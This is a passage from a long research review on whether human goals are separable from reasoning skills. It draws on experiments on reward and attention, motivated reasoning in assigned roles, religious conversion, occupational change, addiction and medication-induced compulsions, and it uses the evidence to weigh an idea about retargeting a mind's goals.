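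People have good reason to ignore the previously rewarded colours, and looking at them saves no effort. Anderson, Laurent and Yantis also found, in *Learned Value Magnifies Salience-Based Attentional Capture* (2011), that conspicuous distractors slowed people down more if their colour had previously earned a large reward than if it had earned a small one. This difference disappeared over several hundred trials.

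*Reward can modulate attentional capture, independent of top-down set* raises the possibility that the effect comes from repetition, not reward, because people looked for the same colours again and again during training. *Distractors associated with reward break through the focus of attention* describes how Mike Le Pelley and colleagues avoided this problem. The colour of a distractor indicated how much a correct response would earn, but the distractor was never the target, so people had no reason to select it. Distractors signalling a large reward still slowed people down more than those signalling a small one.

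Offering larger rewards doesn't necessarily help people ignore such distractors. In *Reward predictions bias attentional selection* (2013), Anderson and colleagues paid people during the second phase too, with the amount depending on the target's shape. The old colours distracted people most when they had just received a high reward and expected another, although the new rewards didn't depend on colour.

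This effect changes where attention goes, but a goal-neutral engine would not produce it just because running the engine takes effort. An engine that weighed effort against reward would ignore the old colour, which no longer earns anything. The effect looks more like the residue of the previous task in the switching experiments, where the old goal left a trace in the machinery that the new goal has to use. The delays are a small fraction of a second, and they don't suggest that people reason any worse once they have found the target. But they are a problem for the idea that a goal is stored in one place. If engineers retargeted a mind by resetting only its outermost goal, it would still notice the things it had learned to notice under the old one.

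### What higher stakes buy

The chance to earn a reward can improve performance on tasks that depend on staying alert. In *Physiological Predictors of Operator Performance*, people responded faster and missed fewer signals when they could earn a reward, and the reward increased their speed more when the task was demanding. *Beyond Looking for the Rewarded Target* found that reward made people search a display more efficiently, mainly when they were looking for high-reward targets.

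The type of incentive matters too. According to *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying the distinct motivational influences of reward and punishment*, people tend to respond faster when they earn rewards for doing well and more cautiously when they face penalties for doing badly. Someone who measured only accuracy might conclude that people reason better under the threat of a penalty, when they are only trading speed for accuracy. The paper's explanation is that people weigh the possible outcomes against the cost of effort in both cases, so this is a case of allocation entanglement.

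Shashidhara, Mitchell and colleagues (2019), in *Progressive recruitment of the frontoparietal multiple-demand system with increased task complexity*, studied how reward affects the multiple-demand network while people solve mazes. They made the task harder by combining two simple tasks, or by adding time pressure, with the maze fading while people planned a route. On some of the fading mazes, people could also win a substantial reward. Simple tasks activated only the rear parts of the network, while complexity, time pressure and reward each increased activity across most of it. Reward therefore seems to recruit the same broad set of regions as difficulty, as we would expect if a shared system works harder when more is at stake. However, greater activity alone is not evidence of better planning.

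The best test of whether higher stakes improve reasoning is *Cognitive Biases* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2023). The researchers offered 1,236 students in Nairobi up to $1.30 or up to $130 for correct answers. The larger bonus was more than a typical participant's monthly income. Each student first answered questions that tested for one kind of bias for no bonus, then questions that tested for a different kind for one of the two bonuses, assigned at random.

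The problems included Wason's cards, in an abstract version and a more intuitive one. Another asked for the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of those test positive, while 95 of the 990 without cancer also test positive. The answer is 8 out of 103, or about 7.8%, but people usually give a much higher figure because they neglect how rare the disease is. Other problems tested anchoring, the tendency for an estimate to drift towards a number one has just seen. The Cognitive Reflection Test was also included, and its questions have an obvious wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

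The standard bonus made almost no difference to how long people spent on the problems, while the large bonus increased the time by about 40%. But performance improved by a statistically significant amount only on the Cognitive Reflection Test, by about 0.2 standard deviations. People given the large bonus still made errors on 40% to 90% of answers, depending on the task. The samples were large enough to rule out improvements of more than 3 to 18 percentage points. Enke and colleagues had asked 68 researchers and students of experimental economics to predict the results. On average, these forecasters expected performance to improve by 25% with the standard bonus and by another 25% with the large one.

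In terms of the expected value of control, more effort barely raised the probability of a correct answer on most of these problems. Trying might still have been sensible, because with the large bonus each extra percentage point of probability was worth $1.30, as much as the entire standard bonus. However, participants were no more confident in their answers with the large bonus than with the standard one. Enke and colleagues suggest that extra effort helps people resist a misleading intuition but doesn't give them a method for solving the problem if they lack one. This fits the evidence from Wason's task and Duncker's tumour problem, where people needed a suitable description of the problem more than they needed motivation.

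Response time is an imperfect measure of effort, and people may have spent some of the extra minutes rechecking a wrong answer. Still, the result is what we would expect from a goal-neutral engine. Higher stakes made people work longer, which is allocation entanglement. But they reasoned about equally well whether they stood to earn a little or a lot, and the only clear gain came on a test where taking longer helps, so there is no sign of competence entanglement.

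Very large payments can harm performance without any obvious loss of motivation, unlike the tiny payments that made Gneezy and Rustichini's students do worse. In 2009, Dan Ariely and colleagues reported that people in rural India who could win the largest sums did worse at several games of skill, memory and creativity than those who could win less. If the people offered the most were trying at least as hard, this could be competence entanglement. But worry takes up working memory, and people under pressure may attend too closely to movements they would normally make without thinking, so attention could again explain why they did worse.

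These experiments all varied how much a correct answer was worth, but none gave participants a reason to prefer a wrong one. That makes them a weak test for competence entanglement, because a person's goal could distort their reasoning most when they want a particular conclusion to be true. The accountant who hopes to find no errors in the seller's books is in that position, and she would still hope for that if she were paid more for her time.

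## How an assigned side changes what people believe

A route planner's map stays the same when the driver enters a new destination. If people's goals are equally separate from their knowledge, an accountant who switches from working for a company's buyer to working for its seller should still believe the same things about its books. Comparing real accountants can't test this, because some may have chosen their client partly because they already thought well of the company. Experimenters therefore assign sides at random. The two groups start with the same beliefs on average, so if they later disagree systematically, the assignment must have caused it.

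### A lawsuit with two readings

In the early 1990s, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues began a series of experiments based on a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000 after a collision. One student in each pair played the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Both read the same testimony, and each knew the other had read it. Before negotiating, each privately guessed how much a judge had awarded after reading the same material.

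In a 1993 experiment, 160 students were assigned to be plaintiffs or defendants in a lawsuit and guessed how much the judge had awarded. The award was $30,560, but plaintiffs guessed $38,953 on average and defendants $24,426. Because each side erred in its own favour, each expected to do well if the judge decided, which made it harder to settle out of court.

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) reports an experiment that varied when pairs of students learned which side they would take. Some pairs knew before they read the testimony. The others found out only after they had read it and guessed the award. Of the pairs who knew from the start, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of those who learned later.

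The late group made their guesses before they had a side to favour. They then bargained for their side under the same rules, but their views apparently stayed close enough for a deal. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006), a set of lecture slides on this work, gives the hypothesis behind the design, that people find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made. The human mind comes closer here to Carlsmith's clean goal slot, since a goal that arrives after the learning seems to leave beliefs mostly unchanged, while one that is present during the learning shapes them. The explorers and target-seekers at the simulated water tank differed in much the same way.

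Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, tested a remedy for this bias on 49 pairs of business students. Half the students listed the weaknesses in their own case before guessing the award. Without the list, plaintiffs' guesses were $21,783 higher than defendants', and 35% of pairs failed to settle. With the list, the gap was $4,676 and 4% failed. In earlier work, the researchers had told people about the bias, which made no difference. Those people expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune. The students could therefore make a fairly neutral estimate from what they had read, but they did so only when the task made them consider the other side.

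### Advocates who are asked to be neutral

Within a single case, lawyers have to switch between arguing for a client and accurately estimating the chance of winning so they can advise the client. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, studied this switch in 391 law students. In groups of three, they acted out a Supreme Court hearing on insider trading, with one student arguing for the government, one for the defendant and one playing a judge. Afterwards they predicted anonymously which side would win. About 50% of the government's advocates predicted a government win, compared with 20% of the defendant's advocates and 40% of the judges. In most semesters, students had known their role for 40 minutes or less.

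Spamann points out that bias can be detected here without knowing the right answer. The government's chance of winning is a single number, so two randomly formed groups whose predictions differ systematically can't both be right. The comparison doesn't show which group is wrong or how many students are biased. A gap of 30 percentage points could arise even if 70% of the students were unbiased.

In two semesters, a random half of the students saw a message asking them to answer as "a neutral, sober observer". The gap was 26 points for those who saw it and 31 for in-class groups who didn't. This difference was not statistically detectable, but the samples were too small to rule out a moderate effect. This is close to a direct test of retargeting, because the students' goal changed from winning the argument to predicting the result. They kept the beliefs they had formed as advocates.

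### Debaters before and after the debate

Law students are still learning their trade, so studying more practised arguers can help show whether the effect fades with practice. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) studied 473 competitive debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments, where organisers assign sides at random and give debaters 15 minutes to prepare. Just before each debate, the researchers asked them how likely it was that certain factual statements were true. For a motion about freedom of movement in the European Union, one statement concerned the share of British people who thought the Schengen Area did the UK more harm than good. The researchers also asked how likely the side in favour was to win most of the parallel debates, which did not depend on the debater's own skill.

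Debaters assigned to opposite sides of a motion held the same factual beliefs at the start of the tournament. After 15 minutes of preparation, those arguing for the motion rated facts that favoured it 7.2 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did. They were also 5.9 points more confident that their side would win elsewhere. After an hour of hearing the opposing arguments, the gaps were 5.1 and 7.9 points, neither clearly different from before. The debaters had been listening, since at the online tournaments they could list an average of 3.5 arguments for the other side afterwards, up from 2.8. On the second day, the gap in factual beliefs was still 80% of its size just after the debates.

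When the researchers asked debaters before the debate to divide money between a neutral charity and one linked to the motion, the two sides divided it in nearly the same way. Among debaters with more experience than average, the gap between the sides in factual beliefs was less than half as large as among the others, but the gap in confidence was equally large.

### Reasoning towards a conclusion

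The standard explanation for such results is motivated reasoning, which Ziva Kunda set out in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). She distinguished accuracy goals, where people want the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where they want to reach a particular conclusion. A directional goal influences which memories people search, which rules of inference they apply and how closely they check an argument. Kunda argued that people keep the conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that would convince a neutral observer. They believe they are being objective because they don't notice that the goal guided their search for evidence.

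In one of Kunda's experiments, people read an article claiming that caffeine put women at risk of a disease. Women who drank a lot of coffee were less convinced by it than women who drank little. Among men, whom the article didn't describe as being at risk, heavy and light coffee drinkers were about equally convinced.

On this account, reasoning is a search that accepts a goal, but the goal may be a conclusion the person would deny aiming at. That supports Wentworth's view that people can point their thinking at almost anything. It also means that a planner can't rely on its beliefs about the world, because the same reasoning that uses those beliefs may have shaped some of them to suit an earlier goal.

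### Whether skill with numbers makes it worse

If people reason towards conclusions, those who reason well might be better at reaching the ones they want. Dan Kahan and colleagues tested this in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, which they circulated in 2013 and published in 2017. They gave 1,111 American adults a small table of results from an imaginary study. In one version, it was about a skin cream:

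| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

Patients who used the cream did worse than those who didn't, with 75% improving (223 of 298) compared with 84% (107 of 128). The cream looks effective because 223 is the largest number. Other participants saw the same numbers in a table showing whether crime went down or up in cities that had or had not banned people from carrying concealed handguns. The researchers swapped the column headings for some participants, so the correct answer sometimes favoured gun control and sometimes didn't.

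People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream table, but on the gun table they did better mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. The least numerate participants were 25 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer when it suited their politics than when it didn't. Among the most numerate, the difference was 45 points. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people use their skill selectively, working through the percentages when the obvious answer is unwelcome and stopping early when it is welcome. That would be a form of allocation entanglement.

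Later studies have cast doubt on this finding. Cristina Ballarini and Steven Sloman reported in 2017 that they couldn't reproduce it, though Kahan and Ellen Peters disputed their conclusion. In 2021, a large preregistered replication by Emil Persson and colleagues found no support for the idea that numeracy increases the bias. In 2023, Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large probability sample of Americans. The original estimate of the increase was imprecise (20 points, give or take 16), so chance could have exaggerated it. It now looks unsafe to claim that skill makes partisan reasoning worse, but the weaker claim that people more easily accept an answer that suits their side has held up better.

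### People who start with different beliefs

Even the weaker claim may not require any motive. Suppose one person thinks there is a 20% chance that gun bans raise crime, and another thinks the chance is 80%. Both read a study reporting that bans raise crime. Each thinks there is an even chance that the study is sound, in which case it reports the truth, and an even chance that it is worthless, in which case its result is a coin toss. If *p* is the person's prior probability that bans raise crime, Bayes' rule gives

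Pr(sound | report) = *p* / (*p* + 0.5).

| | Starts at 20% | Starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the study is sound, after reading it | 29% | 62% |
| Chance that bans raise crime, after reading it | 43% | 92% |

The sceptic thinks the study is probably worthless, while the believer thinks it is probably sound. Both have followed the rules of probability exactly and moved towards the study's conclusion, though an observer might call them biased. Similarly, someone surprised by the obvious reading of Kahan's table has a good reason to check the arithmetic, whatever she hopes is true. People's politics and prior beliefs are correlated, so a difference between left and right in how people judge evidence can't by itself establish motivated reasoning.

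Michael Thaler devised a way to separate the two explanations. He asked people political questions with numerical answers and had them give a number that they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. A source that was either always right or always wrong then said the answer was above or below that number. By their own estimate, each message was equally likely from either kind of source, so an unbiased person should learn nothing about the source from it. But people trusted the source more when its message suited their party.

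Random assignment of sides also controls for prior beliefs, because the two groups start with the same ones on average. But participants may suspect that the experimenter asked them to argue a position because it is the stronger one, which would make it reasonable for them to believe it more. Schwardmann and colleagues avoided this problem by studying debaters, who know that tournaments assign sides at random. Only 19% of the debaters came close to guessing what the study was about, and excluding them didn't reduce the effect.

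Random assignment doesn't show whether people believe their side because they want it to be right or because they have absorbed a one-sided picture. Spamann notes that the bias persists after the role ends, when people no longer have a reason to favour one side, which fits the second explanation better. In Thompson and Loewenstein's *Egocentric interpretations of fairness* (1992), negotiators recalled more facts that favoured their own side. The debaters came up with, on average, almost one more argument for their side than for the other, and the researchers estimated that this imbalance explained 14% of the gap in factual beliefs and 44% of the gap in confidence. On this explanation, the goal directs people's attention, and they then fail to allow for having looked mostly at one side.

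Which of these mechanisms is at work matters little for the structural claim. Whether people wanted the conclusion or only collected arguments for it, their later beliefs depended on the goal they had been given.

### How large the effect is

To compare the experiments, Schwardmann and colleagues expressed the gap between the sides in standard deviations of people's answers.

| Experiment | What people judged | Gap in standard deviations |
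|---|---|---|
| Thompson and Loewenstein | Fair wage | 0.78 |
| Mock lawsuit, 1993 | Judge's award | 0.83 |
| Mock lawsuit, 1995 | Judge's award | 0.93 |
| Replication of the 1995 experiment | Judge's award | 0.39 |
| Debating tournaments | Facts about the motion | 0.26 |
| Debating tournaments | Chance of winning in other rooms | 0.23 |

Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) replicated the study in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*. Their results were largely in line with the original, but the effect on this measure was less than half as large. Schwardmann and colleagues suspect that journals favour striking results and that laboratory researchers choose topics that leave plenty of room for bias. The effect in the debates also varied greatly between motions. A reasonable estimate is about a quarter of a standard deviation for experienced people, and it could be two or three times that for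 novices judging something as vague as what a judge would award. Being assigned a side shifts people's beliefs but leaves most of what they know about the subject unchanged.

Paying people to be accurate has not removed the effect. The students in the 1995 lawsuit experiment could earn an extra dollar by guessing within $5,000 of the judge's award. At the online tournaments, the prize for accurate answers was either €5 or €50. The larger prize did not change the gap in factual beliefs. The gap in confidence was 9.0 points with the smaller prize and about 5.0 with the larger one, but that difference could have been chance.

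Raising the prize tenfold was a weaker test than it sounds. The margin of error is wide enough that the larger prize could have cut the gap in factual beliefs by as much as 70%. Small errors also only slightly lowered the chance of winning. The tournament's adjudicators, who had no side, had a 69% chance and the debaters about 65%, so bias cost a debater only about €2 on average even when the prize was €50. People may also gain little from trying harder if they don't know where their mistake lies, as with the problems in Nairobi.

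Paying people for accuracy reduces bias more when they are giving answers they don't fully believe. In 2015, John Bullock and colleagues reported that small payments for correct answers narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans on factual questions about politics, probably because some people had been answering to support their party. The debaters' bias persisted when they were paid for accuracy, so it seems to reflect what they actually believe.

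Listing the weaknesses in one's own case worked better than money, and apparently better than hearing them from an opponent, since an hour of opposing arguments left the debaters about as far apart as before. The comparison is rough because the lists came from business students preparing to settle a dispute, while the debaters were trying to win one. But it suggests that people can correct much of the bias if they search for the other side's arguments themselves, though someone with a side to defend has little reason to start that search.

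## What survives when a person's own goals change

The law students and debaters who argued an assigned side were pursuing a subgoal. They gave up nothing they cared about, and their roles ended within hours. Benito's duties were also subgoals. Wentworth's proposal to reset the "outermost call" concerns the goals a person holds for their own sake. Experimenters cannot change those on request, but they do change through religious conversion, addiction and, in some patients, the side effects of a medicine. People also change careers, sometimes because they no longer believe in their old work. If goals and skills are separable, people whose goals change in these ways should be able to pursue the new ones with the abilities they had before.

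### Religious conversion

John Newton, an English sailor, dated his conversion to Christianity to a storm in 1748. He went on to command slave ships until illness ended his career at sea in 1754, and later became a priest and wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace". He did not publicly condemn the slave trade until 1788, in a pamphlet that drew on what he had seen and done as a captain. He was now using his knowledge of the ships for an aim opposed to the one he had acquired it for. We would expect this if skills are separable from goals, although it happened forty years after his conversion.

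Psychologists have mostly asked whether religious conversion changes personality. Paloutzian, Richardson and Rambo (1999) reviewed the research in *Religious Conversion and Personality Change* and concluded that the answer depends on the level of personality. Conversion seems to have little effect on the Big Five traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness to experience), but it can profoundly change people's goals, feelings, attitudes, behaviour, identity and sense of what life means. This pattern seemed to hold for sudden and gradual conversions, and for Western, Eastern and new religions.

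Personality traits that stay stable while a person's goals change are only weak evidence that the person's skills also stayed the same, because a trait such as extraversion describes how someone usually behaves, not how well they plan.

The studies behind the conclusion were also weak, because most questioned converts once, after the event, and relied on their memory of what they used to be like. In a 2003 review of the psychology of religion, Emmons and Paloutzian complained that research relied almost entirely on changes people perceived in themselves. Converts have reason to remember their past as worse than it was, since many churches encourage them to tell their story as a rescue.

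Two studies suggest how much it matters whether personality change is measured from memory or as it happens. In *Personality change following religious conversion* (2011), 60 Slovak converts rated their current personality and their personality before conversion as they remembered it. They reported gains in emotional stability, extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness. *Psychological change before and after religious conversion and deconversion* (Bleidorn, Lenhausen and colleagues, 2024) followed about 20,000 Dutch adults through 11 rounds of a survey, during which 181 became Christians. These converts became slightly less emotionally stable, extraverted and agreeable at the time of conversion, and their well-being did not change. False memories would produce this kind of contrast, although the two groups also come from different countries.

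The best evidence about goals comes from Hong Kong and Macau. For *In Search of the Psychological Antecedents and Consequences of Christian Conversion*, Hui, Cheung and colleagues surveyed 455 non-Christians, of whom 46 became Christians within three years. They compared these 46 with 92 people who had been Christians throughout and 92 who had never been, matched on sex, age, education and income. They measured ten values, which they define as goals that guide a person across many situations.

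Five of the ten values changed differently in the three groups. The converts came to care more about tradition and about the welfare of people close to them, and their interest in achievement fell more steeply than other people's. They also came to value conformity less, although Christians generally value it more than non-believers do. Hui and colleagues suggest that joining a minority religion in a secular city takes some willingness to stand apart. The groups also differed in how their valuing of power changed, mainly because the non-believers came to value it more. The converts' Big Five traits changed no differently from anyone else's.

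These changes were modest, and group differences accounted for roughly 3% to 6% of the variation in how each value changed. The largest difference was in tradition, but that result is less secure because answers to the tradition questions were inconsistent with each other (their reliability was 0.35, and researchers usually want at least 0.70).

A more direct method would be to ask people, before and after conversion, what they are trying to do in their daily lives. Emmons had developed a questionnaire in which people list these strivings. Schnitker, Barrett and Emmons (2014), in *Longitudinal Study of Religious and Spiritual Transformation in Adolescents Attending Young Life*, gave a short version to teenagers about to attend a Christian summer camp. The teenagers found it so taxing that the researchers dropped it from the later rounds, so they could not compare anyone's strivings before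 and after. Only 45 of the 137 teenagers completed every round. Religious or spiritual change predicted gains a year later in a group of qualities that included patience, gratitude and responsibility, but not in the sense that life has meaning. That sense increased with participation in Young Life's activities, which might reflect the company of other people as much as religious belief.

The speed of change is hard to establish because a conversion has a date but the change behind it may not. Bleidorn and colleagues found that converts went to church and prayed more often as their conversion approached, while their belief in God did not increase. In an older study by Paloutzian, which Schnitker and colleagues describe, people who had converted within the past week reported a very strong sense of purpose. Those who had converted a month earlier were no different from non-converts, and those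 at six months were in between. The study compared different people at each stage, so it cannot show whether any individual went through that dip.

William James (1902) thought that in conversion religious ideas move from the edge of a person's mind to its "habitual center of energy". On this view, an existing goal gains influence over the convert's other goals, which lose some of theirs without disappearing. The Hong Kong results fit this, since the converts still valued achievement, but less than before. Zinnbauer and Pargament (1998), in *Spiritual Conversion*, also found that converts were hard to distinguish from students whose religion had changed without any conversion. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, the Hong Kong researchers found that people who lost their faith changed in various ways, and they warned against treating loss of faith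 as conversion in reverse.

All these researchers measured beliefs, traits, values or well-being, and none tested whether converts could still do what they did before. It is common knowledge that an accountant who becomes a Christian can still read a balance sheet. But no study shows whether she reasons as well about her new aims as she did about her old ones, or whether she has become worse at winning a promotion she no longer wants.

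### Changing occupation

Economists have studied something closer to skill, which is how much people can earn after they change occupations. If experience made people better at every kind of work, changing occupations should reduce their pay only a little, but if it made them better only at their own trade, they should lose the pay they had gained through experience.

Kambourov and Manovskii (2009), in *Occupational Specificity of Human Capital*, estimated that five years in an occupation raise a person's wages by 12% to 20%, other things being equal. Once they accounted for occupational experience, time with one employer or in one industry made relatively little difference. Suppose a beginner in an occupation earns $40,000. Five years of experience would raise her wage to between $44,800 and $48,000. If she then moved to a new occupation that paid beginners the same, and lost all of that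 gain, she would keep 83% to 89% of her wage.

People who change employers start serving someone else's aims, as when a lawyer goes from prosecuting to defending without leaving her occupation. Kambourov and Manovskii's estimates suggest that workers keep most of their earning power when they change employers but stay in the same occupation. They lose more when the kind of work changes, even if they are still working for the same reason, such as supporting a family.

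An occupation is a crude unit, though, because some trades resemble each other closely. Gathmann and Schönberg (2010), in *How general is human capital?*, used German data to describe each occupation by the tasks it involves. A baker who becomes a cook will use much more of what he knows than one who becomes a bookkeeper. They found that skills are more portable than economists had thought, that people tend to move to occupations with similar tasks, and that these moves involve smaller changes in tasks as people gain experience. Skill in particular tasks accounted for up to 52% of the growth in individual wages. An earlier version of the paper (Gathmann and Schönberg, 2007) put this share over ten years at 40% or more for university graduates, 35% for the least-skilled workers and 25% for those in the middle.

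The pattern also differs by occupation. In American data, five years' experience raises craftsmen's wages by about 14%, and nearly all of that gain is specific to their occupation, while managers gain mainly from staying in the same industry. Part of a manager's skill may be knowing the customers, suppliers and prices in one industry.

Wages are an imperfect measure of skill, since they also depend on bargaining and luck. People who stay in an occupation for five years are also the ones it suits, which could make experience look more valuable than it is. But people who leave choose their new work, which a retargeted person could not do, so they lose less than they would if someone reassigned them at random.

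Most people who change jobs keep the same final goals, so these figures are weak evidence about what happens when those goals change. They do show what a person would face if her new goals required unfamiliar work. She could presumably plan how to retrain, but she would need years to regain the advantage her old work had given her. Any general planner would work alongside a large stock of skills, only some of which would suit the new goals.

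### Addiction as habit

Addiction usually changes what people do more drastically than conversion does. Someone who once cared about her work, her children and her health may spend most of her day obtaining and taking a drug. There are two main accounts of what has changed. In the first, the drug has become her goal and she pursues it intelligently. In the second, her goals no longer control her behaviour.

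Barry Everitt and Trevor Robbins, two Cambridge neuroscientists, set out the second account in 2005. People first take a drug because they like its effects. With repeated use, the places, people and objects associated with the drug come to trigger drug seeking directly, and control passes from the lower part of the striatum, deep in the brain, to its upper part. In some people the habit then becomes a compulsion that continues regardless of the harm it does them.

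The evidence began with a 2004 study in which Vanderschuren and Everitt trained rats to work for cocaine, then presented a signal they had paired with electric shocks. Rats with a short history of cocaine slowed down, while those with a long history carried on.

*How cocaine addiction can change the brain*, an annotated edition of a 2016 experiment by Karen Ersche and colleagues, describes a test on 125 people, some of them addicted to cocaine. The test used outcome devaluation, as in the earlier experiments with snacks. After long practice, the addicted participants were more likely than the others to keep responding for rewards that had lost their value. This difference did not appear with responses that prevented an electric shock, which the addicted participants were worse at learning.

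The task did not involve cocaine, so its results suggest a general tendency to form habits. That would make addiction a poor example of a changed goal, since the habit may outlast any wish for the drug. *Vulnerability to relapse under stress*, a review of research on emotion and the brain, defines compulsive reward seeking as the persistent pursuit of something the person no longer values.

### Addiction as choice

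Hogarth (2020), in *Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect*, disputes this. He reviewed experiments on animals and people and argued that addicted people act on their goals but value the drug too highly, especially when they feel bad. More dependent people choose the drug over other rewards more often and keep buying it at higher prices. Most studies of people have not found that drug users are more prone to habits. Hogarth thinks the minority that did can be explained by participants who lost interest in a dull task and never properly learned which response produced which reward. Someone who doesn't know what a button does will keep pressing it after its reward has lost its value, which looks like a habit.

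He makes a similar case about punishment. A rat that keeps seeking cocaine despite shocks may be insensitive to punishment, or it may want cocaine more than it fears the shocks. The animals that persist under punishment also work hardest for the drug without punishment, which favours the second explanation.

*Negative mood reverses devaluation of goal-directed drug-seeking favouring an incentive learning account* (2015) tested the two accounts against each other. Smokers learned one response that earned tobacco and another that earned chocolate, then smoked until they had had enough, to devalue the tobacco. Researchers then put some of them in a bad mood and let them choose between the two responses, with neither reward given. The smokers in a bad mood went back to choosing tobacco. That response had never been rewarded while they were in that mood, so no habit could have linked the two.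 They apparently expected a cigarette to help and used what they knew about how to get one. Reading depressing statements likewise shifted choices from food to alcohol among people who drink to cope with low mood.

People also plan outside the laboratory. In 1969, the anthropologist Edward Preble and the economist John Casey described heroin users in New York who worked hard each day to raise money, find a reliable dealer and avoid the police, then started again. A fixed routine would fail as soon as a dealer was arrested. Habit could still play a part, because a person can plan how to get a drug that they want out of habit, or plan every step but the last and take that one without thinking.

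If Hogarth is right, the addicted person's skills have survived and she now uses them to get the drug, as the structural claim predicts. But his account also makes it less clear that her final goals have changed. She takes the drug to escape feeling bad, and she presumably always wanted to escape that feeling. The drug is then an instrumental goal that has grown out of proportion, and her concern for her children may be intact but outweighed for now.

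### Paying people to abstain

If drug seeking responds to its consequences, people should stop when something better is available. In 1994, Stephen Higgins and colleagues reported a trial of 40 people in treatment for cocaine dependence. All of them received counselling, and half also earned vouchers for goods whenever a urine test showed that they had not used cocaine. The voucher group stayed abstinent for an average of 11.7 weeks in a row, compared with 6.0 weeks for the others. In the voucher group, 75% completed the 24-week treatment, compared with 40% of the rest.

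Kevin Volpp and colleagues tried something similar with 878 smokers at an American company, offering half of them up to $750, paid in stages, for attending a programme and quitting smoking. Nine or twelve months later, 14.7% of those offered money had quit, compared with 5.0% of the others. Six months later, after the payments had ended, the quit rates were 9.4% and 3.6%.

The trials count against the strongest version of the habit account, because a pure habit should not respond to a voucher that arrives after the test. Everitt and Robbins could reply that a strong enough reason allows deliberate control to return. Hogarth and Field (2020), in *Relative expected value of drugs versus competing rewards*, reviewed experiments in which drug users chose between a drug and another reward. Drug-related cues, changes in the drug's value and drawbacks to taking it could all shift their choices.

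The money worked by adding a competing reason not to use the drug, and some people relapsed when the payments stopped. So these people still wanted the drug, and they still had their other concerns. An engineer who changed one goal in such a mind would still have to deal with its other goals.

Addiction also makes it harder to compare a person's skills before and after her goals change, because the drug acts on the brain she plans with. According to the cocaine study by Ersche and colleagues, earlier experiments suggested that cocaine impairs users' processing of information about consequences, so that they fail to adjust when a goal's value changes. A drug user may therefore plan badly because her goals have changed or because the drug has affected her brain.

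### Compulsions caused by a medicine

Shah asks whether one could edit an adult's brain to change the target of its search. The nearest natural case is a side effect of drugs for Parkinson's disease. The disease destroys neurons that supply dopamine to the parts of the brain that control movement. Doctors often prescribe dopamine agonists, which act on the same receptors as dopamine. Areas concerned with reward lose less dopamine early in the disease, so a dose that helps a patient walk may overstimulate those areas. Some patients who had shown little interest in gambling become unable to keep away from it.

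In 2010, Daniel Weintraub and colleagues reported on interviews with 3,090 patients at 46 clinics in the United States and Canada about four kinds of compulsive behaviour.

| Behaviour | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| Compulsive buying | 5.7% |
| Problem or pathological gambling | 5.0% |
| Binge eating | 4.3% |
| Compulsive sexual behaviour | 3.5% |
| At least one of the four | 13.6% |

The separate figures add up to more than 13.6% because 3.9% of patients had two or more of the problems. Among patients taking an agonist, 17.1% had at least one of the problems, compared with 6.9% of the other patients. The rates for the two most common agonists, pramipexole and ropinirole, were similar.

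The change can be quick. M. Leann Dodd and colleagues described 11 such gamblers in 2005, seven of whom had started within three months of beginning the drug or raising the dose. Eight patients could be followed up, and all of them stopped gambling after their doctors reduced the dose or withdrew the drug, so their old goals had evidently not been erased. Clinicians also report that patients often hide their debts from their families, which takes planning and suggests that they still care what their families think.

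This looks like a goal that a chemical can insert and remove while the rest of the mind carries on. But an agonist may act on something other than the goal. Valerie Voon and colleagues found in 2010 that agonists made susceptible patients learn faster from winning. Suppose a player keeps an estimate *v* of a slot machine's chance of paying out. After a win she raises it by *a*(1 − *v*), and after a loss she lowers it by *bv*, where *a* and *b* are her speeds of learning from wins and losses. If the machine really pays out with probability *p*, her estimate settles around the point where the two adjustments balance:

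*v* = *pa* / [*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*].

If she learns equally fast from wins and losses, *v* equals *p*, and she is right on average. If the machine pays out 30% of the time and she learns three times as fast from wins, *v* is 0.9/1.6, or about 56%. She would then gamble more because the drug has distorted her beliefs about the machine, even though she wants money no more than before.

A drug might also change how much a person cares about the future. In a 2011 study that grew out of the same large survey, Voon and colleagues compared 282 patients who had compulsions with 282 who did not. Those with compulsions were more impulsive and more inclined to choose a smaller sum now over a larger one later. In the earlier notation, this is a lower γ, the factor that discounts later rewards. With a γ of 0.99 a day, $80 in a month is worth about $59 now, so a person will wait for it instead of taking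 $50 today. With a γ of 0.98, it is worth about $44, so she will take the $50. Every plan with a delayed payoff now looks worse to her, even though she values money as much as before.

The drug would resemble a new entry in a goal slot only if it raised the value of gambling itself and left her learning and patience unchanged. The evidence points to wider effects. Researchers disagree about whether patients with compulsions do worse than other patients on general reasoning tests, and the disease can also impair planning. So these cases show that a chemical acting on the brain can, within weeks, change what a person pursues, but they don't show that it does so without changing how she reasons.

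The survey also can't show how much the drug contributed, because doctors had not assigned it at random. Patients with compulsions were more likely to be young, unmarried, smokers, or from families with gambling problems. The agonist may bring out an existing inclination. Five in six patients who took an agonist had none of the four problems. But doctors have seen similar compulsions in people who take the same drugs for restless legs, so the compulsions don't require Parkinson's disease.

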